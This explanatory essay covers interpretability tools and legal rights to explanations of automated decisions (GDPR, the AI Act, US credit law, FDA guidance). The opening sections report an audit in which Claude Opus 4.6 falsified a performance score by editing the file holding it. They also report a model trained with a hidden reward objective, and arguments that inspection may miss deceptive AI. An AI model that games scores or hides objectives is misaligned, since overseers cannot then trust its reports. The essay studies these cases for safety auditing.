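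Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As the model wrote the false figures, the Jacobian lens listed "manipulation" among its top words. Anyone who checked the file would have caught the false score, but the lens gave internal evidence that the model had not simply misunderstood the task.

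Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 auditing experiment. At the start of the model's answers, even to a simple multiplication problem, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. Nanda was impressed, because finding this objective had taken many researchers a lot of work. But he adds that training a model to have one narrow flaw may make concepts related to that flaw unusually prominent inside it, and a flaw in a real model may be less obvious.

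Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the models. Nanda's team has repeated the core findings about the lens on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. That is reassuring about the tool, but it does not check what Anthropic reports about its private models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about the card for another Anthropic model. The AI systems that evaluated the model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

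### What inspection can miss

Each tool shows only part of what happens inside a model. The Jacobian lens can identify a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single unit of text for it, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues found that models carry out well-practised tasks largely without the patterns that the lens detects. They warn that the lens might therefore miss a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour.

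The lens's output may be hard to interpret. From a list containing "reward", a reader cannot tell whether the model is pursuing a reward, avoiding one or merely reading about one. An AI investigator used the lens to assess claims about six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as it did with a more expensive tool that describes internal activity in sentences. On a transcript about exploiting a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the other tool, partly because it judged the lens's evidence too ambiguous. However, the researchers had taken the right answers from the other tool's findings, so the test could not show whether either tool was correct.

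False alarms become a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Suppose only one in a thousand systems that pass the outside tests is flawed, and the internal check has the same error rates as before. Among 10,000 such systems, it will flag 7 flawed ones and about 500 sound ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss some important things. He recommends using it to suggest what to investigate, and considers it less useful for confirming a suspicion.

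Nanda had made a broader argument in 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Many people in AI safety reason that a deceptive system could imitate good behaviour perfectly but could much less easily fake its internal workings. Nanda once agreed. He now thinks that people who reason this way hold tests of behaviour to a strict standard but don't apply it to inspection. Researchers who inspect a model may find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they can't easily show that they didn't miss it. Their tools also introduce errors, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

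One reader replied that companies put great effort into making their models' answers sound friendly. The answers may therefore reveal less than they do in experiments, and the internal activity may be more reliable. That is a good reason to include inspection, and Nanda agrees that it can add evidence that outside tests do not. But he rejects the hope that it could provide near-certainty about systems far more intelligent than people. He prefers a mixture of imperfect methods, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he singled out probes, simple detectors that recognise one chosen concept in a model's activity. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to understand models completely in favour of methods it could check on practical tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

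A hospital needs to know whether its lung system is safer for patients than the alternatives. This does not require near-certainty, so an imperfect inspection can help.

### How the findings reach users

The doctor will probably never see a list of internal patterns, and she would have little use for one during an appointment. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, such lists were little help even to the language model that stood in for human auditors. Such evidence is useful to specialists who have time to follow it up. The doctor receives their findings as external assurance, when the hospital tells her that an independent auditor has inspected the system and which patients she can rely on it for.

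She and the hospital then depend on the auditor much as they would on a testing laboratory. A company may refuse the auditor access on the grounds that inspection would give away its secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run any analysis on the model through a controlled connection, without being able to copy its parameters.

A hospital should also ask how the auditor's methods perform on systems whose flaws are already known. An auditor who finds nothing may have used a check that detects 70 per cent of the flaws that outside tests miss, or one that detects 10 per cent. With the earlier figures and the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a flaw would be 1.5 per cent after the first check and 4.3 per cent after the second, which is hardly better than after the outside tests alone.

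## What the law requires an explanation to do

A hospital can pay an auditor to inspect its lung system, but a person whose bank refuses her a loan usually knows only what the bank tells her. Several laws therefore give people a right to an explanation or require companies to provide one.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What they can do with it | Must it allow comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
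| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person an automated decision affects | Contest the decision | No, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret its output and use it properly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The staff overseeing the system | Disregard or override its output | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person a decision affects | Exercise other legal rights, such as a right to complain | No |
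| US credit law | The applicant a lender refuses | Correct mistakes, or improve a later application | No |
| US rule on clinical software | A health professional | Review the basis of a recommendation | No, but the software should normally offer options |

### A ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When a company relies on a contract or on consent to make such a decision, the person can contest the result, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

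In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which gave her little basis for contesting the refusal.

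The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough, so the ruling in effect legally requires explanations to be faithful. The Court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for them.

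For the same reason, a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the decision so that the person can understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. The Court added that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but the Court does not require one.

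The customer might still be unable to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the same method had produced over a year. The list would have let her test the company's account against other people's results. The Court of Justice did not require the company to provide all of this. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

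The right also depends on how far a human takes part in the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling, in the SCHUFA case, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule merely by buying its scores from someone else. But the rule may not apply if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, or if a doctor makes up her own mind about a biopsy. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they are still under negotiation.

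### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including the credit-scoring systems listed in Annex III and many medical devices covered by Annex I.

Article 13 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. In the biopsy case, these articles would give the doctor information about the system's test record and the power to reject its recommendation. But they would not necessarily give her a reason to reject it for this patient, or evidence for a repeat scan, because the maker has to provide information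 that helps explain individual outputs only "where applicable".

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system owes this explanation, not the maker. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it will mainly be used where a human made the final decision. It also covers only systems listed in Annex III. The patient with the lung nodule could not use it, because his hospital's system falls under the rules for medical devices.

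A bank might try to comply with Article 86 by writing, "An AI system assessed your ability to repay, and a member of staff reviewed the result. The main elements were your income, your debts and your payment record." This describes the system's role and lists the main elements, and mentioning a human reviewer makes the process sound careful. But it doesn't tell the applicant what she could dispute. The courts may require more, especially if they follow the Court of Justice's reasoning on the GDPR and ask whether the explanation lets her challenge the decision.

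The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the National Law Review, the first date applies to credit assessment and the second to AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit how both articles apply to products whose safety laws already give equal protection.

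The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it, the Act generally covers it only once its design changes significantly, so many systems may escape the rules for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore never have to give its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

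### Reasons for refusing credit

The United States has a narrower rule, but it applies whether a human or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular meant that a lender could not excuse itself because its model was too complex to yield reasons, or simply say that the applicant had failed to meet its proprietary standards. A CFPB circular from September 2023 said that lenders may not tick a reason on the regulator's sample form if it does not accurately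 describe why they refused the application.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency withdrew multiple pieces of guidance on credit refusals based on AI. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation. Applicants have the same right as before, but it is less certain how the regulator will apply it to complex models.

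A lender can follow the rule and still tell the applicant very little. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of saying that the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time.

### One refused loan under two rules

Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the bank's software rejects her application without human involvement. The software adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 100, but she gets 88.

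| Factor | Her data | Her points | Average points of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85 per cent | 10 | 28 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 5 | 14 |
| Income | Above average | 36 | 31 |
| Payment record | No late payments | 37 | 28 |
| Total | | 88 | 101 |

An American lender may choose its reasons in several ways. One that the official commentary accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. She is 18 points below it for her card balances and 9 points below it for her time at the address. The notice might therefore give two reasons:

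- proportion of credit limits in use
- length of residence

Both reasons are true, and she can use them to decide which facts to check. But she can't tell from them how much either one mattered, or what would have been enough for approval. She might decide to stay at her address for three years before applying again. Even if that earns her the maximum 15 points, her total will be only 98, and the bank will refuse her again unless something else has changed.

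Under the GDPR, a bank could send her the following explanation:

"We used your card balances, time at your address, income and payment record. You are using 85 per cent of your card limits. If you had been using less than 50 per cent, we would have approved the loan. A longer time at your address would not have been enough on its own."

If using less than half of her card limits earns 25 points, doing so would have brought her total to 103. She now knows that paying off part of her card debt would help more than waiting. The explanation compares her application with altered versions of it, so she can also use it to decide what to do next.

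It also helps her contest the refusal. Suppose the bank has counted a card that belongs to someone with the same name, and she is really using 40 per cent of her limits. The European explanation gives her the incorrect figure the bank used and shows that correcting it would reverse the decision. The American notice names the same factor but need not give the figure. If the bank used a credit report, another American law lets her see that report, where she may find the mistake, but she still would not know that the mistake had caused the refusal.

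The difference depends partly on the bank's goodwill. A less helpful bank could tell the European applicant only that it would have approved the loan if her income had been much higher. That also accurately describes how different data would have changed the result, and the Court of Justice did not say that the change must be one she can make. She might then not think to check her card balances. Neither rule requires the bank to tell her whether it would approve a smaller loan, or how it treated applicants like her. Without knowing how it treated those applicants, she would struggle to show that it had discriminated against her.

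### Clinical software that a professional can check

For some American medical software, the quality of the explanation helps determine whether the product needs approval at all. A 2016 law excludes certain software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, interprets the law's four conditions:

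1. The software does not analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision instead of replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The hospital's lung system fails the first condition because it analyzes scans. The guidance mentions software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. No explanation could exempt such a system, but a program that took the findings from a radiologist's written report and listed options for follow-up might be exempt.

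The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they built the software, what data it used and how well it performed in validation studies. Most of this concerns the software in general, not the doctor's patient. The FDA also recommends giving the doctor relevant information about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In the biopsy case, a warning that two measurements came from different places in the lung would have been more useful than a page about validation.

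The rule also favours comparison to some extent. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs, gives the basis for the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient, which a doctor could use to compare the drugs. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation of the 2022 version. The software can therefore rule out the alternatives before the doctor sees them, although she may need to check that step.

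The FDA acknowledges that people over-rely on automated suggestions, particularly when they are in a hurry. It therefore considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

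People who have enough time to review an AI's output may not use it, and Spillner and colleagues' participants often only glanced at the output. The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can review the software's advice. A developer could therefore fill a screen with references that reassure doctors, even if few doctors open them. If the product also met the other conditions, it would avoid FDA review as a device, and patients would lose that outside check in exchange for an explanation that few doctors read. A regulator could guard against this by asking developers to show that doctors catch planted errors with the software's help.

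### Trade secrets and the cost of disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. A lender that has spent years improving its model loses its advantage if a competitor can copy the model. One explanation reveals little, but a competitor that collected thousands could reconstruct much of the model. Applicants who learn the exact cut-offs may also adapt to them without becoming more likely to repay. The woman in the example could move some of her card debt to a loan the bank doesn't count, apply the next day and pass.

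The Court of Justice dealt with secrecy by requiring a regulator or court to weigh the interests in each case. It rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. Case-by-case weighing can protect both sides, but it is slow, and few people would persist for years over a dispute like the phone customer's, which concerned a contract for €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. She was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later, when the Court of Justice gave its judgment and left the Viennese court to apply it.

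Disclosure also costs money. The EU justified delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules partly by the risk that missing technical standards would greatly increase compliance costs. In the United States, the law firm Krieg DeVault lists reducing compliance burdens among the CFPB's considerations in withdrawing guidance.

Requiring accurate reasons for refusals can also hurt borrowers. If a bank can't extract such reasons from its best model, it may have to use a less accurate one, which will refuse some people who would have repaid. Those people would get a clear explanation for a refusal that the better model would not have made. This objection is serious when the difference in accuracy is large. But credit data usually come in tables, and Rudin argues that simple models often do almost as well as complex ones on such data.

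Banks can also tell an applicant what would have changed her result without publishing the model or even understanding all of it. They can change her data and run the model again, which takes little work once they have the software. The objections are much stronger against handing over the formula, which the Court of Justice does not require and would not accept as an explanation on its own.
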